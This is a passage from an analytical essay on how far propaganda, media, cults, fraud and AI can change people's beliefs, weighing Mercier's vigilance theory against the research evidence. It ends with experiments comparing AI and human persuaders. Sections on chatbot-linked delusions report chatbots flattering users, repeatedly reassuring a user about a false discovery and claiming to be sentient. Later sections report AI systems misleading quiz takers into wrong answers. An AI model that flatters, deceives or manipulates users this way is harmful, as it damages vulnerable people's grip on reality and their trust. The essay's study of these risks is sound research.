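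The political scientist Haifeng Huang suggests that states also spend heavily on propaganda few people believe in order to display their power. For *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), he surveyed students at a Chinese university. Those with more exposure to the state's political education were no more satisfied with the government than the others, but they thought it was better able to keep control of society and were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that when a government can make everyone sit through dull and implausible lessons, students can conclude that it is powerful and that resisting would be dangerous, even if they don't believe the lessons.

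Huang's students were not randomly assigned, so those who had paid more attention to the lessons may already have been different. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), he used survey experiments and found that crude propaganda made Chinese people think worse of the government, but also made them less willing to protest. This offers an explanation of why workers don't rebel that doesn't assume they are gullible. A researcher who asked only whether people liked the government more would have counted the propaganda as a failure, but a "minimal" effect on attitudes can come with an effect on behaviour that is useful to the government.

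### Children who heard nothing else

The strongest evidence against Mercier's account comes from people who were children under the Nazis. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used German surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked seven questions about Jews. The sample was about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, in 264 towns and cities. People counted as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

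About 4% of the whole sample met the standard for committed antisemitism, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s, who were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended. After allowing for education, sex and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that this group was 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, among whom the rate was 3.6%. The gap was visible more than fifty years after the regime fell, whereas the effects of campaign advertisements usually disappear within weeks.

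Among people born in the 1920s, the pattern was the same for average attitudes and for committed antisemitism among women, but it was missing among the most extreme men. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and didn't live to answer the survey. Fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity under the Nazis.

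The Nazi regime rewrote the whole school curriculum around race and made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory. In the organisation's official training handbook, 45 of the 105 pages covered racial ideology. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children took in their daily nationalist instruction "as naturally as our morning milk".

Existing prejudice also mattered. Parties whose main policy was hostility to Jews stood in German elections from the 1890s, and Voigtländer and Voth sorted towns by how well these parties had done between 1890 and 1912. Just over 2% of people were committed antisemites in the third of towns where the parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. Growing up under the Nazis also had a greater effect in towns that had voted for these parties. Voth told the Associated Press, as The Forward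 reported, that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe".

But Voigtländer and Voth's estimates suggest that prejudice amplified the effect of the teaching and was not necessary for it. Even in towns where antisemitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Where those parties had won 10% of the vote, the gap was about 8 points. Many of the towns with no votes had no antisemitic candidate to vote for, but the results were similar when Voigtländer and Voth left those towns out. A small vote for such parties doesn't prove that a town was free of prejudice, so Mercier could still say that the schools were building on existing prejudice. Even so, the teaching doubled the number of committed antisemites, which is a large effect by the standards of this literature.

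The study can't show exactly which part of childhood under the Nazis was responsible for the effect. The effect was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members, so Voigtländer and Voth conclude by elimination that schools and youth groups caused most of it. Every child went to a Nazi school, so there was no unexposed group of the same age to compare them with. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which could have shaped their views.

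The laboratory evidence helps explain why children were so open to this teaching. People check a claim against what they already know, and a seven-year-old knows very little about Jews or race. Checking the source didn't help either, because children normally have good reason to trust their teachers, and youth leaders and books gave the same account. Sperber and colleagues warned that vigilance works poorly when many seemingly independent voices repeat one source, and the Nazi state arranged for children to hear such voices throughout the day. Parents could have contradicted the teaching, but Heck recalled that few were brave enough.

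The effects also reached later generations. Towns with an especially high share of extremists among people born in the 1930s also had more antisemitism among people born after the war, even those born after 1975. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found evidence that parents had passed their attitudes on to their children.

### A news channel that people chose to watch

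Watching Fox News was voluntary, and its viewers had plenty of alternatives. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative channel in October 1996. Cable companies could carry only a limited number of channels and signed contracts with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got the channel years apart. By November 2000, about a fifth of towns had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* used these accidental differences in timing to compare how the Republican vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel, using data from 9,256 towns.

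The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns that did not. Republican vote shares in the two groups had moved in parallel at earlier elections, before the channel existed. Because only about 35% of households could receive Fox News, the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That was still probably enough to decide the 2000 election, because George W. Bush won Florida by only a few hundred votes.

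The persuasion rate, which adjusts for how many people a message reaches and how many of those already agree, depends on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox News in the past week, which gives a rate of 3% to 8%. Counting only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of continuous viewing makes the audience three to five times smaller. The same change in votes is then attributed to fewer people, so the rate rises to 11% to 28%.

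DellaVigna and Kaplan also tested whether viewers corrected for the channel's bias. Viewers who don't yet know that a channel leans to the right may take its praise of Bush at face value, but once they realise, they should discount it, and the effect should shrink. The effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. This is some evidence against vigilance about sources, although viewers may have known about the slant and liked it. The channel also raised turnout, particularly in Democratic districts, so part of its effect came from getting conservatives to vote rather than from changing anyone's mind, which Mercier's account allows for.

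Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had treated as having no access to Fox News in 2000 did have it. Using better records, they reduced the earlier estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers needed another source of chance variation to measure its effect, and they used its channel number. People who flick through channels in order are more likely to stop at number 25 than at number 65, and cable companies had mostly assigned numbers in the order new channels signed up. A lower number led people to watch about 2.5 minutes more Fox News a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. A similar test for the liberal channel MSNBC gave an estimate close to zero, but it was too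 imprecise to be useful.

Martin and Yurukoglu built a model of how people choose what to watch and how what they watch changes their politics. They used it to estimate how much lower the Republican vote share would have been without Fox News.

| Election | Reduction in the Republican share without Fox News (pp) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

The effect grew because more people watched and the channel moved further to the right. Viewers who liked its politics watched more, which moved their views further in the same direction and made them like the channel more. Repeated viewing can build up a small effect in this way, unlike a campaign leaflet that people see once and throw away.

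The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. They come from a model that extrapolates from a few extra minutes of viewing to a country with no Fox News, and it is hard to know what conservatives would have watched instead. Even half the estimated 2008 effect would be far larger than the average of about 0.1 points that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact late in a general election, though Fox News reached the same people every week for years.

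Martin and Yurukoglu also estimate that Fox would have attracted more viewers with more centrist coverage, so a channel seeking only the largest audience would have had less political influence. Even a channel seeking only influence can't move so far from its viewers' tastes that they stop watching. Those tastes limit how much a persuader can say at any one time, but they can change.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

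The Russian campaign to influence the 2016 American election had far less contact with its audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts in which it posed as Americans. In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Gregory Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds. They had surveyed the same people several times during 2016, so they could see whether answers changed more among those exposed to more Russian posts.

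The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. During the last month of the campaign, people's feeds contained about 25 times as many posts from national news media as from these accounts.

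The study was observational and covered only Twitter, and its sample of 1,500 can't rule out a small effect that would have mattered in a close election. The Russian posts were a tiny part of what people saw, and most went to people who didn't need persuading, so even excellent messages could not have done much. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many voters would have resisted a persuader who had more of their attention.

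### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The Rwandan genocide raises the question of whether propaganda can push people to kill. Between April and July 1994, Hutu militias, soldiers and civilians murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM encouraged hatred of Tutsis before the killing started and urged people on during it.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott, estimated the effect of the radio station RTLM on participation in the Rwandan genocide. He compared villages that could receive RTLM with similar ones where hills blocked the signal, and measured participation using prosecutions in the local courts that Rwanda later set up to try people who had taken part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of participation, to the station. Much of its effect on militia violence came through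 neighbouring villages, as groups recruited people from places that had no reception.

The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that RTLM had only marginal effects. Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed said they joined in after local leaders, neighbours or armed groups came to recruit them, and many said they feared what would happen if they refused. Convicted killers have reason to say they had no choice, but they had just as much reason to blame the radio. Gordon Danning later argued that predicted radio reception is a poor guide to who actually listened, which would undermine the comparison between villages.

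These views are closer than they may seem. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of participation would have happened without the station. And his estimate doesn't show that the broadcasts made listeners hate Tutsis. RTLM also told them that the authorities supported the killing and that others were joining in. People who already feared Tutsis or the militias could have acted on that information without changing their opinions. A later experiment in Rwanda suggests that radio can work this way. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation or to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought other people would accept and how they behaved, but had little effect on their personal beliefs.

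Mercier's account fits the Rwandan evidence better than the evidence from German schools, but it is less reassuring in the Rwandan case. If a broadcaster can move tens of thousands of people to take part in murder without changing their beliefs, stable beliefs aren't much protection.

### What happens when censorship ends

A state that controls the news may also persuade people by leaving things out, since people can't be vigilant about reports they never hear. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang describe an experiment with about 1,800 students at universities in Beijing, including a control group. They gave some of the students free access for 18 months to software that bypassed the government's internet controls.

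Chen and Yang gave students in China software that let them reach blocked foreign news sites. Access alone had almost no effect, as nearly half of the students given only the software never used it and the rest spent almost no time on those sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly through paid quizzes on it. These students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, became less optimistic about the Chinese economy and reported different plans for their future. These changes lasted to the end of the study.

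The students who were given only access kept their beliefs because they didn't know what they were missing and didn't look, not because they resisted persuasion. Students who were also given a reason to read changed their minds a good deal. Mercier could fairly count this as people responding sensibly to better information. But years of censorship had left them with beliefs that they gave up when they saw the evidence, and their own defences hadn't led them to look for it.

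Students passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang used a simple model to estimate that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained access to an uncensored internet, because most wouldn't use it and the few who did would tell too few others.

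## Cults, frauds and chatbot-linked delusions: strong influence on a few people

Experiments on persuasion mostly report averages, but some people have been influenced far more than any average suggests. They have given up careers for a new religion, sent their savings to a stranger or come to believe that a chatbot had revealed a great discovery to them. Such stories spread because they are unusual. To learn about persuasion from them, we also need to know how many people encountered the same persuader and were not convinced.

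### Who joined the Unification Church

The Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in 1954. By the 1970s many people in the West thought it brainwashed the young. Its converts, known as Moonies, gave up good prospects to sell flowers and hand out tracts, and married partners Moon chose for them. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the movement.

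The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, and counted how many joined the movement (Barker 2011, *Stepping out of the ivory tower*). Nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book about the study, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits at about the same time got very similar results.

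The share is much smaller if we count everyone who ever visited a centre. Wikipedia's article on Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 of them were still in the movement two years later. Publicity had even less effect. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, cites a late-1970s survey of just over 1,000 Americans in their late twenties and thirties, in which only 3% had not heard of Moon and only 1% admitted to admiring him. She thinks the movement probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West.

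So the workshops were far from irresistible, but they may still have been powerful. Writers who believe in mind control replied that 4% was remarkably high for one short event. They noted that only about 1% of the crowds at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward, and those people went home to their ordinary jobs. The comparison is rough, because someone who volunteers for a residential workshop is probably more interested than someone in a stadium crowd.

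There was no randomized control group, so we don't know how many of the volunteers would have joined without the workshop. If hardly any would have, the persuasion rate was about 4%, within the 3% to 8% that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News. But joining affected how people spent years of their lives, so it was a bigger change than switching a vote.

It was also hard to tell in advance who would join. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed psychological tests comparing members with the general population and found little evidence that converts were unusually weak or pathetic.

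The People's Temple is a much more extreme case. In November 1978 its leader, Jim Jones, and over 900 followers died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, in what Barker describes as a suicide ritual that the community had rehearsed. Many of the dead had not chosen to die, including nearly 300 who were under 17 and several people who were shot as they tried to escape. The settlement was in a remote jungle, so Jones controlled much of what his followers heard and whether they could leave, a degree of control that few persuaders have.

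### "Brainwashing" in the Korean War

The idea that captors could remake a prisoner's mind spread during the Korean War. Mercier argues that exhaustion doesn't make people gullible, citing in part how few American prisoners chose to go to China. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War reported in *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955) that enemy forces captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. Investigators found grounds to charge at most 192 of the survivors, or one in 23, with serious offences against their comrades or their country. The committee judged the percentage of sincere converts to communism "infinitesimal".

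The Korean War Educator, a history website, lists 21 Americans who refused to go home. (Mercier's figure of 23 includes two men who changed their minds before the deadline.)

The captors changed almost nobody's sincere beliefs, but they had more success in getting prisoners to do things. Of 78 men whom they put under various forms of duress, 38 signed false confessions to waging germ warfare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude coercion from persuasion, so these confessions don't count as persuasion by their definition.

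The psychologist Edgar Schein studied both these soldiers and Western civilians whom the Chinese government had imprisoned. His *Brainwashing*, written around 1960, reports virtually no ideological conversion among the soldiers. He estimates that perhaps no more than 50 civilians went through the full programme of "thought reform". Lasting change was rare even among them, and he thinks it happened only when the prisoner had some predisposition to it and the prison regime was highly effective. Some who changed had second thoughts once home, but several still believed they were guilty of the crimes they had confessed to.

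These results support Mercier's view that people are hard to convert, but they also suggest that the persuader's skill mattered. Almost all the successful cases came from one prison in Peking. Schein thinks this was partly because its staff were more skilled and highly motivated. The soldiers' captors largely gave up trying to convert them after mid-1951, so the failure in the camps is weaker evidence about what a determined and competent persuader could have done.

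### Fraud and its repeat victims

Victim Support's *A shocking rise in fraud incidents* reports about 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that the offender and the victim had no contact in 79% of incidents, as when a thief uses stolen card details. That leaves fewer than 900,000 incidents in which a fraudster could have persuaded the victim.

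Losses from imposter scams, in which a fraudster poses as a bank, a business or an official, are uneven. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of these scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that roughly four in five of the people who filed these reports lost nothing. Among the rest, the median loss was $700, although some lost more than $1 million. Dividing $3.5 billion among the roughly 200,000 people who lost money gives a mean of about $17,500, or 25 times the median, so a small number of very large losses must account for most of the money.

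Scams that depend on a longer relationship tend to take more from each victim. Fraud.org's *New Report* on 2025 scams gives median losses of $15,000 for friendship and sweetheart scams and $30,000 for investment scams. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses that year of $929 million to confidence and romance fraud and $8.6 billion to investment fraud. Offenders often spend a long time building what looks like a real relationship before they ask for money, according to CIAC's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million in a year as reports* (2026).

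All these figures leave out people who never complained. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an official who calls reported losses "just a fraction" of the real ones.

Fraudsters' records avoid this problem. The National Institute of Justice funded researchers at RTI International to analyse databases that US postal inspectors had seized from four mail-fraud operations. The databases showed that more than 1.3 million people had paid over nearly two decades. Of these, 62% responded to more than one mailing and 8.8% responded more than 20 times. A small minority accounted for most of the losses. Victims in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their fifties.

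The databases list only people who paid, so they can't show how many threw the letters away. But the chronic victims are a problem for Sperber and colleagues, who expect people to stop trusting a source that has misled them. Perhaps these victims thought each letter came from somebody new, or never accepted that they had been defrauded. Whatever the reason, the checks that protect most people repeatedly failed for these victims.

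### Delusions and attachments in chatbot conversations

In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto with no history of mental illness. After asking ChatGPT a question about the number pi, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous uses. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over three weeks. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the replies reassured him. He gave up the belief after describing the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which rated it almost certainly false.

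Brooks checked what he read, as the theory of vigilance predicts, but mostly by asking the source he needed to doubt. Maynard warned that AI might weaken vigilance in this way. The case also shows that a second, independent source could quickly undo beliefs the first had built up over weeks.

Other cases have more obvious risk factors. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2025 on a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she had a history of depression and anxiety, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep. By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

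In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people, chosen because they said a chatbot had harmed them. They classed 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and found that 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the system as sentient. Without logs from similar people who were not harmed, we can't tell how much the chatbots' messages contributed to the harm.

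OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog in 2025 about people close to them and estimated that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people develop chatbot-linked psychosis each year, depending on how strictly it is defined. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. This is probably an undercount, because doctors would record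 chatbot use only if it came up.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The study examined only the conversations, so it can't show how many of these users ended up with false beliefs.

### Cause or coincidence

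None of these figures shows how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Researchers who pooled studies from many countries estimated in 2019 that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop one each year even if the chatbot did no harm. Many of them would probably talk to it about their delusions.

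It is also often unclear whether the illness or the long chatbot conversations came first. Someone in the early stages of mania sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk about them at three in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. The long conversations could then be a symptom of the illness, even if they also make it worse.

Experiments have not settled the question. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants largely chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

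Changes to a chatbot could provide better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The users were much the same before, during and after the update, so a change in the rate of crises would suggest that the chatbot's behaviour contributed. No change would suggest that users' vulnerability explains more, although a few days of exposure might be too short to show an effect.

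### Wishes or skill?

Mercier generally explains such cases by saying that people change their minds a lot when they already want to. He told 80,000 Hours that converts usually find a religious group that suits their practical needs. They may like belonging to a group, helping others or doing what their family and friends already do, and they take on the group's beliefs later. In the same way, a lonely person wants the romance to be real, and someone in debt wants the investment to pay. On this view, the persuader offers what people already want and needs no special skill.

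Mercier also distinguishes "intuitive" beliefs, which guide what people do, from "reflective" ones, which they may hold just as confidently but rarely act on. His example is people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 but show no fear of saying so in public. He thinks people are less careful about beliefs that have few consequences for them. This explains many of the strange things people say, but not the cases here, in which people acted on their beliefs. Unification converts gave up their careers, romance fraud victims sent money, and Brooks spent three weeks on his supposed discovery.

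The demand account fits much of the evidence. Most people who came to the workshops went home, most who reported imposter scams had lost nothing, and Schein thought that genuine change needed a predisposition. But a wish for love, which is common, doesn't by itself lead someone to send $15,000 to a stranger, and getting them to do so may well take skill. Barker wrote that the Unification Church filled a gap that young people already sensed in their lives, or that others could easily bring them to sense. In the second case, the persuader was creating some of the demand.

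Attachment to chatbots gives some reason to think the same. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from an online forum about relationships with AI companions. About 10% described a relationship that began unintentionally, during ordinary use such as work on a project, and 6.5% described deliberately looking for a companion. This is only suggestive, because most posts didn't mention how the relationship began, and people may not admit that they looked for a companion.

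Even if Mercier is entirely right about demand, a persuader who can find willing people does not need to overcome anyone's resistance. Suppose that one person in 200 would respond to a given approach. A human who can manage ten long conversations a month would need 20 months, on average, to find one. A system that can hold 200,000 conversations at once would find about 1,000 straight away. People are equally resistant in both cases, but the system can talk to far more of them. A popular chatbot doesn't have to search for them, because hundreds of millions of people come to it every week.

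The number of willing people still sets a limit. Nearly everyone in the American survey had heard of Moon, yet his movement stayed tiny. And the people easiest to win over may not be the most useful to a persuader who needs a few well-placed allies.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that a persuader moves one person in 1,000 by 80 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and has no effect on anybody else. The average shift is 80/1,000, or 0.08 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

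n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the average shift. If s is 25 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625/0.0064, or about 1.5 million. Yet if the same persuader reached a population of a million, it would make 1,000 converts. The table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller shares.

| Share who move 80 points | Average shift (points) | People needed in each group | Converts per million |
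|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.5 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 | 150 million | 100 |

An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would include one such convert on average, and about 37% of the time it would include none.

A small average is therefore weak evidence that nobody moves far, but it limits how many people can have. If nobody moves in the opposite direction and the average shift is 0.5 points, at most one person in 160 can have moved by 80 points. In a country with 50 million adults, that could still be more than 300,000 people. A small average isn't evidence that a few people moved far either, since a tiny shift in everybody would produce the same figure.

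Researchers could look for rare converts with far fewer participants by counting the people who move 80 points. If nobody in the control group moved that far, about 8,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a rate of one in 1,000. But some people misread the scale or click in the wrong place. If such mistakes produced an 80-point change in one person in 1,000 in both groups, the experiment would need about 23,500 people in each. Several published studies are larger than that, so their data could rule out some rates of extreme change after a single message or conversation.

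The persuasion experiments could not rule out the kind of influence that Brooks or the victims of romance fraud experienced, which built up over weeks or months. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to a campaign designed to produce a delusion or empty a bank account. The evidence will have to come mainly from records of real cases, such as Barker's lists of workshop guests, the fraudsters' databases and the chatbot companies' logs.

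## Experiments that set AI against skilled human persuaders

If people's resistance sets the limit on persuasion, and the best human persuaders have already reached it, an AI with more knowledge and faster replies should do no better with a similar audience. If the AI does better, the humans had not reached the limit. A tie is harder to interpret, because both might have reached the limit or the AI might be no more skilled than the humans.

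An AI has to outperform skilled human persuaders to show much about the limits of persuasion, because anyone with some talent and a reason to try can beat a bored volunteer. Most early comparisons used ordinary people recruited online.

### Contests with amateurs

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents also received demographic details about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This figure doesn't measure how much more persuasive GPT-4 was.

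In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others exchanged messages with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

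Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. The table shows how often the quiz takers were correct.

| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The effects look larger as persuasion rates. When arguing for the truth, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2/29.8), and humans corrected 26%. When arguing for a falsehood, Claude changed about 22% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones (15.1/70.2), and humans changed 11%. Both were roughly twice as persuasive when arguing for the truth, as the theory of vigilance would predict. But Claude's falsehoods worked almost twice as often as the humans',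 so the quiz takers' defences did not limit every persuader equally.

Quiz takers became warier of Claude as they went on. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, almost entirely because people followed it less often when it argued for wrong answers. After staying at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People may have expected a machine to know the answers and so lost more trust in it when it got one wrong.

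The lead also depended on which AI model was used. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 did not do significantly better overall than the humans from the main experiment, although it was better at misleading people.

### Tournament winners, canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger human opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants had a text conversation about a British policy proposal, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement with it before and after. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers used AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and told these systems to persuade by providing information.

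The random laypeople were a representative sample of British people on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The selected laypeople had finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals they thought they could argue best, and everybody argued for those.

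Random laypeople won a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. In each of the other groups, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. It averaged £8 to £10 and was larger the closer their results came to the AI's.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
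| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | | | | 13.9 |

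The AI's lead ranged from 8.2 points over random laypeople to 4.1 points over coached debaters, and every lead was statistically significant. (The researchers estimated these leads with several statistical models, so they don't exactly match the differences in the table.)

The coached debaters were members of the elite group who came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed people's views. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their estimated gain in persuasiveness in a direct comparison was only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

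No individual human persuader matched the AI. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The AI also led on all ten issues.

The AI did particularly well with people who disagreed at first. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Some of these people probably held weak opinions and would have changed their answer if simply asked again, so the 16.5-point gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Campaign messages about familiar candidates showed the same pattern.

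### Why the humans seemed to have reached a ceiling

Human persuaders within each group differed very little in how persuasive they were. The standard deviation of their true effects was about 0.7 points. If a typical debater moved people by 8.3 points, one two standard deviations better would have moved them by 9.7.

The AI moved listeners by 13.9 points, eight standard deviations more than the average debater. From the human results alone, one could reasonably have concluded that even the best persuader could move listeners by at most about 10 points in a quarter of an hour. The debaters had similar results because they shared a limit on their own ability to persuade, and listeners would move further than that.

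The 0.7 figure is rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in interpreting older evidence. For example, the small differences between presidential advertisements in 2020 could reflect either a limit on what voters would accept or a limit on what anyone can fit into a short advertisement.

### AI at human speed

The limit that the human persuaders shared seems to have been their writing speed. In the test that held AI to human length and pace, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds and kept its messages to about the length of a debater's. Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target:

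next target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

where

- E is the debaters' average message length;
- M is the AI's average length so far;
- p is the share of the planned conversations that are already complete.

Suppose E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations. The target for the rest is then (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words.

The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI. Longer conversations do not explain the full-speed AI's advantage, since its conversations averaged 6.5 turns and the slowed AI's averaged 6.4.

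The tie suggests that the AI's wording was no more persuasive than that of well-prepared humans. When it could write only as much as they did, its wider knowledge gave it no advantage. One explanation is that listeners have a limit on how far a given amount of material can move them. Another is that the AI writes about as persuasively as a champion debater, and a better writer could have done more with the same 55 words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the slowed AI was not clearly a better persuader than the people it was competing with.

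### How many claims fit into a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the full-speed AI won because it could give people more information. They used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure called claim density. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The debaters made about 3 before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards.

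Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain in persuasion. Participants' ratings also fit the explanation that making more claims is more persuasive. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned by nearly 12 points each, but their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation by only 6 or 7.

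A rough calculation shows how the gains would diminish. Suppose that

effect = a + b × ln(claims)

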